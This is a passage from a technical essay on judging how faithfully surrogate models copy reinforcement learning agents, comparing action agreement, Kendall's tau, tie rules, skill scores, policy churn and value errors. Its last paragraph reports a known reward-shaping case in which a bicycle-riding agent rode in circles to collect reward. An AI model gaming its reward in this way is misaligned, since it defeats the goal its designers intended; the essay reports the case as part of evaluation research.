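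After each round of pruning, Ringer and Tokic also merge any two neighbouring leaves that contain the same action. This doesn't change how an action tree behaves, but in a tree that stores values, it could combine a leaf where the wrong action is worth 30 less than the right one with a leaf where it is worth only 0.5 less.

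## Measuring agreement beyond the chosen action

Papers on surrogates rarely report how well a surrogate ranks the actions the agent didn't choose. The most informative comparison comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16. They used three kinds of training target and measured both action agreement and Kendall's tau. Stockfish is a search engine, not a reinforcement learning agent, and values a move by looking ahead through the possible replies. But it gives every legal move a value, as a DQN does for its actions, so training a surrogate of either involves the same choice of target.

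### Three targets from one chess engine

Ruoss and colleagues took positions from games people played online, gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move, and expressed each evaluation as a percentage chance of winning. To compare targets, they used networks with 9 million parameters and positions from 1 million games.

One network learned the value of every legal move. It receives a position and a move, predicts the win percentage, and plays the move with the highest prediction. Another learned only the value of the position. To choose a move, it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The third learned only which move Stockfish rated highest, and its probabilities rank the legal moves.

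| Training target | Picks Stockfish's move | Kendall's tau | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | 63.0% | 0.259 | 83.3% |
| Value of the position | 58.5% | 0.215 | 77.5% |
| Best move only | 56.7% | 0.116 | 65.7% |

Compared with training on move values, training on the best move lowers agreement by a tenth but lowers tau by more than half, from 0.259 to 0.116. If no moves tie, these values mean that the networks put 63% and 56% of move pairs in Stockfish's order, when guessing would give 50%. The agreement figures alone therefore make the networks look much more alike than they are. The puzzle scores also differ more than agreement does, partly because solving a puzzle takes a whole sequence of correct moves, so mistakes accumulate.

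The two measures diverge even more in other networks in the study. A convolutional network (a design common in image recognition) trained on move values picked Stockfish's move in 37.6% of positions and had a tau of 0.171. A four-layer transformer trained on move values reached 44.3% and 0.179. Both ranked the moves better than the best-move network, which agreed with Stockfish far more often, but they also had about 30 times as many training examples.

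### The same comparison with equal data

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same million games provide 1.6 billion move values but only 55 million position values or best moves. To find out how much the extra data mattered, Ruoss and colleagues trained each of the three networks on 40 million examples and had them play one another. The table gives each network's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, relative to that of the best-move network. A player rated 250 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about four fifths of the available game points.

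| Training target | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, training on move values no longer produces a stronger player than training on position values, since the 12-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on either rating. But the network trained on move values still has the higher tau. Ruoss and colleagues expected this because learning every move's value indirectly trains a network to rank moves. The extra data therefore explains the lead in playing strength, but the lead in ranking comes at least partly from the training target.

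The network trained on position values ranks moves surprisingly well, given that no training example compares two moves. It ranks them by evaluating the position that follows each move, which is easy in chess because the rules determine that position exactly. A surrogate for the delivery robot could do the same only if it had a model that predicted the result of each action.

The best-move network remains about 250 points behind even with equal data. Its labels take no less computation to produce, since finding the best move means evaluating all 30 or so legal moves, but training then discards everything except which move was best. Ruoss and colleagues think this lost information is the main reason for the weaker play. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

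Even if the claim about playing strength is right, the ranking might not improve as much, because a low-temperature distribution would contain almost no information about the order of the poor moves.

Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, provides some indirect evidence. Its released network learned to predict how often a search visited each move, so each training target covered several moves. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found that when this network fails a puzzle, it ranks the winning move second 71% of the time. Action agreement scores these near misses the same as if the network had ranked the winning move last.

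When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further through self-play, the puzzles it newly solved were ones where it had already ranked the winning move second or third. It newly solved none where it had originally given the winning move a probability below about 0.05. They had no matching network trained on best moves alone, so their result doesn't show that the broader target caused those high rankings.

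### Two winning moves with the same value

A set of values can also fail to rank the actions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of its usual evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues converted every forced win to 100%, so a move that forces mate in three has the same value as one that forces mate in five. They also divided the win percentages into 128 bins and trained the networks to predict the bin, which is the top one for both moves.

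In a game against a person, one of Ruoss and colleagues' networks could force mate in three with one knight move or in five with another, and it played the slower one. Its training target did not favor the faster win. The network also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any, and sometimes draws or even loses as a result. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by consulting Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all had predicted values above 99%.

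Finer bins wouldn't solve the problem. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) explain that simple binning loses information, and recommend a loss that spreads each target over neighbouring bins according to its exact value. Ruoss and colleagues used this loss and got higher agreement than with squared error (61.8% against 58.9%) and higher tau (0.257 against 0.240). The loss can preserve small differences between values that fall in the same bin, but it can't separate two moves that are both worth exactly 100%.

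The conversion to percentages also compresses large advantages that don't involve a forced mate. The formula is

win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c))

where c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. Any lead of more than about 13 pawns falls in the top bin, and any deficit of more than about 13 pawns falls in the bottom one. An agent that discounts later rewards would keep the two mates apart. With a discount of 1% per move, a win three moves away is worth 0.970 and a win five moves away is worth 0.951.

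Exact ties also affect action agreement. When several moves share the highest value, Ruoss and colleagues arbitrarily choose one of them as Stockfish's best move. A network that plays another of the tied moves counts as disagreeing, so even a perfect copy of the values could score below 100%.

### Most pairs are far from the top

A surrogate that always picked the best action and ordered the others at random would have an average tau of 2/n, where n is the number of actions. That is 0.5 for the robot's four actions but 0.067 for a chess position with 30 legal moves, where only 29 of the 435 pairs of moves include the best one. The best-move network scored 0.116 without always finding the best move, so its probabilities must contain some information about how the other moves rank.

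Most legal moves in the chess data are bad for the player, so tau mainly measures how well a network orders moves that a competent player would reject. This may be why even the network trained on move values scored only 0.259. Stockfish's limited evaluation time doesn't seem to be the main reason, because giving it ten times as long per move raised tau only from 0.256 to 0.259.

*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) describes the same problem with rankings of Wikipedia pages. Ranking pages by their number of incoming links produces almost the same top 20 as PageRank, which also depends on how important the linking pages are. Yet tau between the two rankings is only 0.75, because they order huge numbers of obscure pages differently. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, tau is 0.31.

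Tau can also be misleadingly high. The closeness measure ranks almost random pages at the top. Its tau with harmonic centrality, a much more sensible measure, is still 0.92, because the two agree almost exactly on 89% of the pages.

Vigna's solution is to give more weight to pairs near the top. If r is an item's rank, starting from 0 for the highest, the weight of a pair is

w(i,j) = 1/(rᵢ + 1) + 1/(rⱼ + 1)

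When there are no ties, the weighted tau is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the weight of all pairs. With these weights, the correlation between incoming links and PageRank rises to 0.95, and the correlation between closeness and harmonic centrality falls to 0.28. For a surrogate, the ranks can come from the agent's own ranking.

### What to do with ties

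A tree that learned only from the agent's actions may have a leaf that gives corridor A 100% and the other three options 0%. This leaf puts three pairs in the right order and leaves the other three tied. Its tau depends entirely on the rule for ties:

- Leaving tied pairs out gives 3/3 = 1.
- Counting them in the denominator gives 3/6 = 0.5.
- Treating them as discordant gives (3 − 3)/6 = 0.
- The standard tie correction gives 0.71.

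The tie-corrected tau is

τ = (C − D) / √((P − Tₐ)(P − Tₛ))

where P is the number of pairs, Tₐ is the number tied in the agent's ranking and Tₛ is the number tied in the surrogate's. For this leaf it is 3/√(6 × 3). If the surrogate gives every action the same score, the denominator is zero and tau is undefined. Ruoss and colleagues don't state which rule they used, which makes their scores harder to compare with those of other studies.

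The rule for counting ties can change which method looks best. *Ties Matter*, a study of automatic measures of translation quality, found this with a version of Kendall's tau that counts predicted ties as discordant.

In that version, giving equal scores can only lower a translation measure's result. *Ties Matter* (2023) instead recommends pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a measure either ranks correctly or correctly scores as tied. Since most measures almost never produce exact ties, the paper also picks a threshold for each measure and treats smaller differences in score as ties.

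### Scoring the robot's surrogates again

The same idea works for an agent's values. If differences of 0.5 or less don't matter to the person studying the delivery robot, the two corridors, worth 10.0 and 9.9, count as tied. That person can ignore the pair and compute tau on the other five, or use pairwise accuracy, which credits a surrogate for showing the corridors as tied. Pairwise accuracy counts two of the surrogate's scores as tied if they are within a threshold, which is chosen to best suit that surrogate's scores. Vigna's definition also allows other weights, so a pair can count in proportion to the difference between the agent's two values.

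The table gives these scores for the three earlier surrogates and two new ones. One of the new surrogates copies the agent's values but swaps those of waiting and the stairs. The other is the leaf that outputs only corridor A.

| Surrogate | Tau, tie-corrected | Top-weighted | Near-ties ignored | Pairwise accuracy | Weighted by value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (stairs valued at 8) | 0 | 0.31 | −0.20 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
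| Y (corridors swapped) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Z (evenly spaced scores) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Waiting and stairs swapped | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Names only corridor A | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Plain tau penalises swapping the corridors, which differ by 0.1, as much as swapping waiting and the stairs, which differ by 24. Top-weighting makes this worse because it penalises Y more heavily for swapping the corridors, which rank first and second, and gives little weight to errors about the stairs, which rank last. It is useful for checking whether a surrogate orders the agent's top few choices correctly, but not whether it identifies disastrous actions.

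Ignoring near-ties or weighting by the value gap puts Y well ahead of the surrogate that prefers the stairs to waiting. Of the five scores, only pairwise accuracy penalizes Z. Z's scores for the actions are evenly spaced, so any threshold that ties the two corridors also ties corridor B with waiting, and waiting with the stairs.

A tolerance can also remove too many pairs. In the open hall, where the options are worth 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.5, a tolerance of 0.5 leaves no pairs to score. A study that uses a tolerance should therefore report how many pairs remain, and ideally the results for several tolerances.

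### Agreement with an agent that repeats itself

High action agreement can also be misleading when the agent usually takes the same action. If the robot drives forward in 95% of the recorded states, a surrogate that always predicts "forward" has 95% agreement without using any information about the state. A surrogate with 97% agreement makes only 40% fewer errors than this trivial rule.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that includes this comparison:

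skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / reference's disagreement)

Burger measures disagreement as a squared difference in probabilities, but the formula works just as well with the share of states where the actions differ. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative skill means worse than the reference.

| Agent's most common action | Surrogate's agreement | Skill |
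|---|---|---|
| 95% of states | 97% | 1 − 3/5 = 0.40 |
| 95% of states | 90% | 1 − 10/5 = −1.00 |
| 25% of states | 90% | 1 − 10/75 = 0.87 |

The same 90% agreement is impressive for one agent but worse than always guessing the most common action for the other. Qian and colleagues recorded an agent that took a single action throughout Ms. Pac-Man. For that agent, the reference guess is never wrong, so skill is undefined, which is more informative than a score of 100%. The agreement figures for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* are also hard to compare without knowing how often each agent took its most common action. A tree with one question would be a more demanding reference and would show how much the rest of a larger tree adds.

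Burger's main experiment shows that an average can also hide errors where a decision is close. Burger trained a network to sort points into two classes, chose 50 points where its output barely favoured either class, and fitted a logistic model to the network's behaviour around each one. Average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the chosen point. Only 4.3% of the test samples were that close, so they hardly affected the average. The equivalent check for an agent is to report agreement separately for states with a small action gap.

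Burger fitted each logistic model twice, once to the network's class decisions and once to its probabilities. Near the chosen points, the squared error was 0.1094 for the models fitted to decisions and 0.1093 for those fitted to probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than the decisions, but the extra information apparently didn't help because a logistic model's boundary must be straight. This was a small artificial task with two classes, but a very small tree might have the same limitation.

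### When actions and values give different verdicts

Measuring actions and values separately can show that a surrogate is improving in one respect but not the other. On mountain car, Dahlin and colleagues trained ordinary decision trees of depth 2 to 9. Agreement rose with every added level, but the error in state values also increased slightly. On cart-pole, the error generally fell up to depth 8 while agreement stayed about the same.

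Good performance may have increased the measured error of the deeper mountain car trees. State values reflect the rewards earned, so a tree that reaches the hilltop sooner than the agent has a different state value, which counts as an error. Trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the agent. The two measures also used different states, with 10,000 grid points for agreement and only 400 starting points for state values.

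Dahlin and colleagues also tested trees on a racing game with 12 actions, using screen images as input. On each of three tracks, trees of depth 16 or more matched nearly all of the agent's actions and drove as well as it did. But the test frames were a random tenth of the frames from the same few episodes used for training, so many of them probably had near-duplicates in the training data. The trees might agree with the agent much less often when the car leaves the agent's usual path.

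*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement on actions and on two values, expected task reward and risk, for agents that have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Risk is the expected penalty for safety violations. The surrogate is a graph in which each node groups similar states and shows both values, and each arrow shows an action and where it tends to lead. The plain agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard training method. AdvExRL and RRL-MF add a separate safety policy to it, while SQRL trains for the task and for safety together.

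| Agent | Actions matched | Error in task value | Error in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 63.4% | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| SAC under attack | 42.8% | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| AdvExRL | 34.25% | 32.6% | 33.2% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 27.4% | 48.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 25.6% | 62.8% |

The graph for SQRL matched about half as many actions as the graph for plain SAC, yet of the five graphs it had the lowest error in task value and the highest error in risk. It would therefore be relatively good for predicting reward but the worst for finding dangerous states, a difference that a single fidelity score would hide. Shefin and colleagues suggest that risk is harder to isolate when an agent learns the task and safety together.

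These graphs represent different agents, so a low score may mean that the agent is hard to summarise, not that the method worked badly. The errors in risk are also large. Shefin and colleagues describe them as below 33.5%, but only the graph for AdvExRL meets that limit. Because each node's values are averages over the actions the agent takes there, they don't show how the agent would rank the alternatives.

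For the two agents with a separate safety policy, Shefin and colleagues also checked how often the graph correctly identified which policy had chosen each action. Its accuracy was 94.7% for RRL-MF and 59.2% for AdvExRL. But most of RRL-MF's actions came from the task policy, so always predicting the task policy would also have scored well for that agent.

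## Whether the agent's own ranking is stable and meaningful

Tau and value error both treat the agent's ranking as correct. But in many states the agent would have ranked the actions differently if training had stopped slightly earlier, and some of its values are for actions it has hardly ever tried.

### One update can change the choice

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly an agent's choices change during training. Training consists of many gradient updates, each of which adjusts the network to reduce its error on a small batch of past experience. For two versions of an agent, π and π′, the change in state s is

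W(s) = ½ × Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

If both versions always take their highest-valued action, W(s) is 1 when they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. The average of W(s) over states is then 100% minus the action agreement between the two versions.

Schaul and colleagues studied DoubleDQN and R2D2, two relatives of DQN, on 15 Atari games. R2D2 has a memory and trains on much larger batches. Both agents keep an older copy of their network for computing training targets. Whenever that copy was exactly one update old, the researchers compared it with the current network on states from the agent's stored experience. A single update changed the best action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Late in training, after scores had stopped changing, an update still changed the best action in about 5% of states, even on Pong, where the agent was arguably playing perfectly.

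The size of the effect surprised people who work on these agents. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the best action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000. At the measured rate, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its best action about a million times in the average state.

Two versions of R2D2 that are 100 updates apart usually differ in their best action in 20% to 60% of states, and versions 20 updates apart differ almost as much, so the changes don't simply accumulate. This suggests that the best action keeps switching in some states and stays the same in the rest.

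### Which states and actions are involved

Schaul and colleagues counted which actions replaced which when the agent switched, and most swaps were between actions with different effects. Equivalent actions therefore don't explain most of the switching, even though there can be many of them. In Pong, for example, R2D2 chooses from 18 actions, but only moving up, moving down and staying still matter. When they gave the agent three copies of every action, the swaps still didn't concentrate among the copies.

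Small action gaps explain part of the churn. Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues trained the agent with advantage learning, which widens the gaps by lowering the values of all actions except the best. Holding the training data fixed or replacing the agent's estimated targets with returns from actual play made little difference, but freezing all but the last layer of the network made a large one. They conclude that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a deep network, in which an update for one state can shift the values in every other state.

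Two different actions can be equally good. In Catch, a small game where a paddle has to catch a falling ball, Schaul and colleagues could calculate the true action values. Late in training, churn was concentrated in states where the true action gap is zero, often because the ball is still high and the paddle has plenty of time. In states where the choice matters, the agent's top-ranked action changed less and less often. If Atari agents behave similarly, much of their churn is harmless, but nobody can calculate the true gaps in Atari to check.

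A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. On Freeway, two of three training runs collapsed to a score of zero, and those two runs had much less churn than the one that learned the game.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) later found churn in algorithms other than DQN: PPO and two methods for continuous control, TD3 and SAC. Widening PPO's networks increased churn. Adding a penalty for changing the network's outputs on states outside the current batch reduced churn and usually improved the agent's performance. With networks four times the usual width, the penalty raised PPO's return on a simulated four-legged robot from about 3,014 to 4,917.

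Churn also seems to get worse in agents that learn one task after another. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, link this to the agent's gradual loss of its ability to learn. As the network's responses to different states become more alike, training on one batch disturbs more of its responses to other states. Reducing churn improved performance in most of their 24 test environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same problem by adding a fixed pathway to the network. A surrogate of an agent that is still learning may therefore go out of date quickly.

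### What 90% agreement is worth

A surrogate that matches a DoubleDQN agent in 90% of states may agree with it about as well as the agent agrees with its own previous version. This comparison is an inference, since Schaul and colleagues did not test surrogates, and the two agreement rates may come from different sets of states. The surrogate's mismatches are still errors, because people usually copy an agent after training has ended, when its network is fixed.

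Comparing the agent with its previous version helps interpret the surrogate's disagreements. Suppose the surrogate and the previous version each differ from the agent in 100 of 1,000 states. If 80 of those states are the same, the surrogate errs in only 20 of the 900 states where the agent's choice held steady, or 2.2%. If only 10 are the same, as expected by chance, it errs in 90 of the 900, or 10%. Agreement is 90% in both cases, but in the first the surrogate mostly misses choices that the next update might have reversed anyway, while in the second it mostly misses choices that look like settled preferences.

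Schaul and colleagues tracked only the best action, so their results don't show how stable the ranking of the other actions is. With 18 actions, 136 of the 153 pairs don't include the best one.

### When wrong values do no harm

An agent can act well even if its values are inaccurate. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) explains why for agents with two actions. If every value is off by less than half the action gap, the better action still ranks first. If the errors are larger, the agent may choose the wrong action, but then the gap must be small, so the agent loses little expected return.

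To turn this into a limit on lost reward, Farahmand assumes that small gaps are rare. The share of states whose gap is above zero but no larger than t is at most c × t^ζ, where c and ζ depend on the task and a larger ζ means fewer near-ties. If no value is off by more than ε, the agent can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε. Such states make up at most c(2ε)^ζ of the total, and a wrong choice there costs at most 2ε, so

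average loss per decision ≤ c × (2ε)^(1+ζ)

The full theorem multiplies this by a constant that accounts for how mistakes affect later states. When ζ is 1, halving the error in the values cuts the limit on the loss to a quarter. In Farahmand's example, a chain of 500 states, each round of computation multiplies the error by 0.95 and the loss by roughly 0.95^1.85. After 50 rounds, the error is down to about 8% of its starting size and the loss to about 1%.

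With more than two actions, the half-gap rule still protects the best action, but it does nothing for the order of the others. The delivery robot would behave exactly as before if its agent valued the stairs at 5 instead of −20, above waiting at 4. Nor would the error spread to other states, because a DQN's training target for an action is

reward + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Only the highest value in the next state enters the target. An error in a lower value doesn't affect the agent's choices or any other value, so good performance is no evidence that the lower part of the ranking is right.

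When two actions have nearly equal values, small errors can change which one the agent chooses. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each learned value as the true value plus noise that averages zero. If the noise in each of the robot's values is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, corridor B ranks above corridor A about 24% of the time, while waiting almost never does. A claim that the agent prefers corridor A may therefore reflect noise, but it is safe to say that the agent prefers either corridor to waiting.

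### Widening the gaps changes the values

Since small gaps make choices fragile, it makes sense to widen them. Advantage learning, in the version that Bellemare and colleagues tested, does this by subtracting part of each action's shortfall from its training target:

new target = usual target − α × (V(s) − Q(s,a))

where α is between 0 and 1. For the best action the shortfall is zero. As *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) explains, the method ideally leaves the best action's value alone and lowers the others. On 60 Atari games, it scored significantly better than DQN on 37 and worse on one.

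The resulting values no longer have their usual meaning. If training converges exactly, the definition implies that every gap between the best action and another action grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.9, the robot's agent would put corridor B 1.0 below corridor A instead of 0.1, and the stairs 300 below it instead of 30. The order of the actions stays the same, and a researcher who knows α can recover the original gaps. Someone who copies the values without knowing that the gaps were enlarged would think corridor B is much worse than it is.

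Another of Bellemare and colleagues' methods, the consistent Bellman operator, can even change the order of the actions. It assumes that the agent will repeat any action that leaves it in the same state. In the cake example, the value of eating cake becomes the value of eating it until the bad state arrives, instead of eating it once. Each action's gap to the best one is multiplied by 1/(1 − γp), where p is the probability that the action leaves the state unchanged. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two actions trail the best one by 1.0 and 0.8. If the first never leaves the state unchanged and the second does so half the time, their gaps become 1.0 and about 1.45, so they swap places. Both orders are valid, because one set of values assumes that the agent takes the action once and the other assumes that it repeats the action for as long as the state stays the same.

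Bellemare and colleagues also describe a "lazy" method that updates a value only when the update would affect the agent's choice. If the agent can store every value exactly, the method still leads to an optimal policy, but it can settle on many different sets of values. The ranking of the poorer actions may then reflect little more than their initial values.

Tang and Berseth's churn penalty is safer in this respect. It discourages sudden changes in the values but keeps the usual training target, so the values should still estimate expected return.

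### Actions the agent rarely tries

An agent learns about an action mainly by taking it. R2D2 takes a random action 1% of the time, so with 18 actions it tries any particular action it doesn't currently prefer once in every 1,800 visits to a state, on average. The network also estimates values for untried actions by generalising from similar states, but nothing checks those estimates until the agent tries the action.

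Churn helps fill this gap because the agent switches between actions that are nearly tied and collects data on both. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN often learned well with no random actions after an early phase, apparently because churn provided enough variety. They expect this variety to favour actions that already look nearly as good as the best. If so, the agent's values for those actions are based on far more experience than its values for actions like the stairs.

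The remaining errors are probably more often underestimates than overestimates. If the agent overestimates an action enough to rank it first, it takes the action, sees the result and corrects the value. If it underestimates a good action, it avoids the action and may never find out. An agent that can't collect new data can't correct its overestimates this way either.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks a number between −5 and 5, with rewards peaking at −2 and 2. The agent learned only from a fixed set of examples between −3 and 0, and it overestimated the value of numbers outside that range. With a weak incentive to act randomly, it still settled on the correct peak at −2, because it hardly considered the numbers it was wrong about. With a slightly stronger incentive, it considered a wider range and followed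 the inflated values away from the real rewards. A surrogate that perfectly copied the values of the agent with the weaker incentive would have copied serious errors, even though that agent acted correctly.

Rewards can distort the ranking too. Chen and colleagues point out that a DQN-type network usually uses a shared representation of the state for all actions but has a separate output for each action. When an action earns a reward, training raises its value in that state and in similar states, including the next one. The action is then more likely to have the highest value in the next state, which raises its training target in the first state again. If this continued indefinitely, a reward of r would push the value towards r/(1 − γ), or 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99.

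In experiments on the Atari game Alien, the action the agent had just taken was unusually often the highest-valued one in the next state. This fits the proposed explanation, but it is weak evidence by itself, because an agent moving down a corridor has good reason to keep going the same way for several steps.

State values can have similar errors. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) reports that in a grid world with four rooms, PPO overestimated the values of places it rarely visited, and its policy got worse there. An untried action often leads to such places, so the error affects any estimate of the action's value. None of these experiments measures how accurate a fully trained Atari agent's values are for the actions it rejects, which is what a reader of a ranking surrogate most needs to know.

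### When log-probabilities can stand in for values

VIPER and similar methods can use a PPO agent's log-probabilities in place of action values, which is exactly right for one kind of agent. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for collecting reward and also for keeping its choices random. In each state, the best probabilities maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α × Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

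The second part is the entropy, a measure of randomness, multiplied by a temperature α (not the α of advantage learning). Adding a little probability to action a changes the total at the rate Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s) − α. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise moving probability from one action to another would increase the total. Therefore Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s) is the same number for every action. That number is the state value, including the bonus for randomness, so

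α ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

The log-probabilities multiplied by the temperature are the advantages. At a temperature of 1, for example, the log-probabilities of the robot's two corridors differ by 0.1, the same as the gap between their values. These values also include future bonuses for randomness, so they don't reflect task reward alone.

The result needs a correction when a method rewards the agent for staying close to a reference policy π₀ instead of for being random. Hussing and colleagues show that each probability is then also proportional to π₀(a|s). If two actions have equal values but the reference policy prefers one by 9 to 1, the agent will too. A researcher has to subtract ln π₀(a|s) from the log-probabilities before treating them as values.

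Comparing states also requires the temperature to be the same in all of them. Hussing and colleagues' proposed method, QED, raises the temperature in states where two separately trained value networks disagree. A difference of 2 between log-probabilities then corresponds to a value difference of 0.2 where the temperature is 0.1, but 2 where it is 1. Based on these log-probabilities, VIPER would give both states the same weight.

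Nothing in ordinary policy-gradient training makes an agent satisfy the equation. Without the entropy term, the total is largest when the best action has probability 1. The log-probabilities of the other actions keep falling as long as training continues, and their final values depend on how training went.

For a policy that applies a softmax to a score for each action, the average update to a score is proportional to π(a|s) × A(s,a). Suppose two actions both have an advantage of −6, but the agent takes one 10% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Training lowers the first score 100 times as fast, although the two actions are equally bad. The scores of equally good actions can also diverge, because the action the agent already takes more often gets the bigger increase, so the agent can appear to strongly prefer one of two actions with the same value.

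Within each round of training, PPO stops rewarding further change in an action's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, so a large advantage and a moderate one may produce similar changes. Tang and Berseth also note that training on one batch can push probabilities in other states past that limit unnoticed.

Many versions of PPO include a small entropy bonus, which pulls the log-probabilities towards the advantages, but the pull on an action weakens as its probability falls. With a temperature of 0.01, the log-probability of the stairs should be about −3,000, and no realistic amount of training would bring it that low. Log-probabilities are therefore most reliable for actions the agent takes fairly often. VIPER's weights, however, depend on the worst action's log-probability, which training has usually adjusted least.

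### Checks on a trained agent

The easiest check is to save several versions of the agent, called checkpoints, from late in training and compare how they rank actions in the same states. For R2D2, comparing checkpoints a few dozen updates apart would show most of the short-term churn in these rankings. A researcher can then report the surrogate's agreement separately for states where the checkpoints agree, and compute tau only on pairs of actions that the checkpoints rank the same way.

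This check can give false reassurance if updates shrink to zero towards the end of training, as they do in many setups. Schaul and colleagues saw churn disappear in one such agent. The final checkpoints then agree because the network has stopped changing, so earlier checkpoints are more informative.

Retraining an agent from different random starting points, or seeds, shows how much its policy depends on the seed. Hussing and colleagues measure this as the average KL divergence between pairs of policies, computed on states the agents visit. On 18 simulated control tasks, standard methods earned high returns but produced very different policies. In a task where a two-legged cheetah has to run, one agent began with a small hop, another walked, and a third took a medium hop before a larger jump. A method called QED reduced the divergence about a hundredfold, with little loss of return when suitably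 tuned.

If an agent's checkpoints agree with each other but agents from other seeds rank the actions differently, the agent has a real preference that the task didn't require. A surrogate can accurately describe this preference as the agent's own, but not as one that any good agent would have. Comparing rankings works better here than comparing probabilities, because a high temperature makes two policies look alike even when their values differ.

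Neither comparison shows whether the values are true, since all the checkpoints and seeds may share an error. To test that, a researcher can force the agent to take its second-ranked action. A simulator that can return to a saved state can measure an action's value directly:

1. Restore the state and take the agent's top action, then let the agent continue normally and record the discounted return.
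2. Do the same with the second-ranked action, or any other.
3. Repeat both many times and compare the difference in average return with the difference in the agent's values.

If returns have a standard deviation of σ, detecting a gap of g takes roughly 8σ²/g² runs per action. With a standard deviation of 1, the robot would need about 800 runs from each corridor to confirm a gap of 0.1, but a handful would show that waiting is worse than either. The check therefore needs the fewest runs when gaps are large, and in those cases it can also expose errors that ordinary play never corrects, such as a staircase valued at 5.

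For an agent trained with advantage learning, the measured gaps should be 1 − α times the network's. For a maximum-entropy agent, the returns have to include the bonus for randomness. For a PPO agent, the measured returns can be used to test directly whether the log-probabilities are valid substitutes for values. If they are, plotting them against the returns should give a straight line in each state, with the same slope in every state. If the slopes differ, the log-probabilities may still rank the actions within a state, but they can't be used to tell which states matter most. If the log-probabilities don't even increase with the returns, a surrogate trained on them would learn a ranking that the measured returns contradict.

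## What actions, rankings and values say about the agent's goals

Some people study a surrogate to find out what the agent's behaviour is aimed at. If they designed the agent, they can look up the reward function they wrote. But an outside auditor may not have it, and even the designers may want to know whether the learned values fit the reward they intended. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from behaviour. This is hard because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and how many remain possible depends on what the surrogate preserves. Most theoretical results assume that the surrogate copies the agent perfectly in every state, so they are upper limits on what a real surrogate can reveal.

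### What the best action leaves open

Even if a surrogate matches the agent's action in every state, those actions are consistent with a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but actions alone can't rule this one out.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that always breaks ties the same way never takes some equally good actions.

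Even with this assumption, they prove that a reward R has the same best actions as the original whenever some function Ψ satisfies

expected value of [R(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the best actions and no others. Ψ is the state value under the new reward. Someone looking for a compatible reward can choose Ψ freely and make every other action fall short by any amount. At the delivery robot's junction, the stairs could trail corridor A by 30 or by 0.001, and corridor B could be the worst of the four options.

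If the surrogate matches the agent only in the states the agent visits, even more reward functions are possible, because rewards in other states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the agent's usual path.

### Reward shaping moves the values but not the gaps

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping, but these rewards can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

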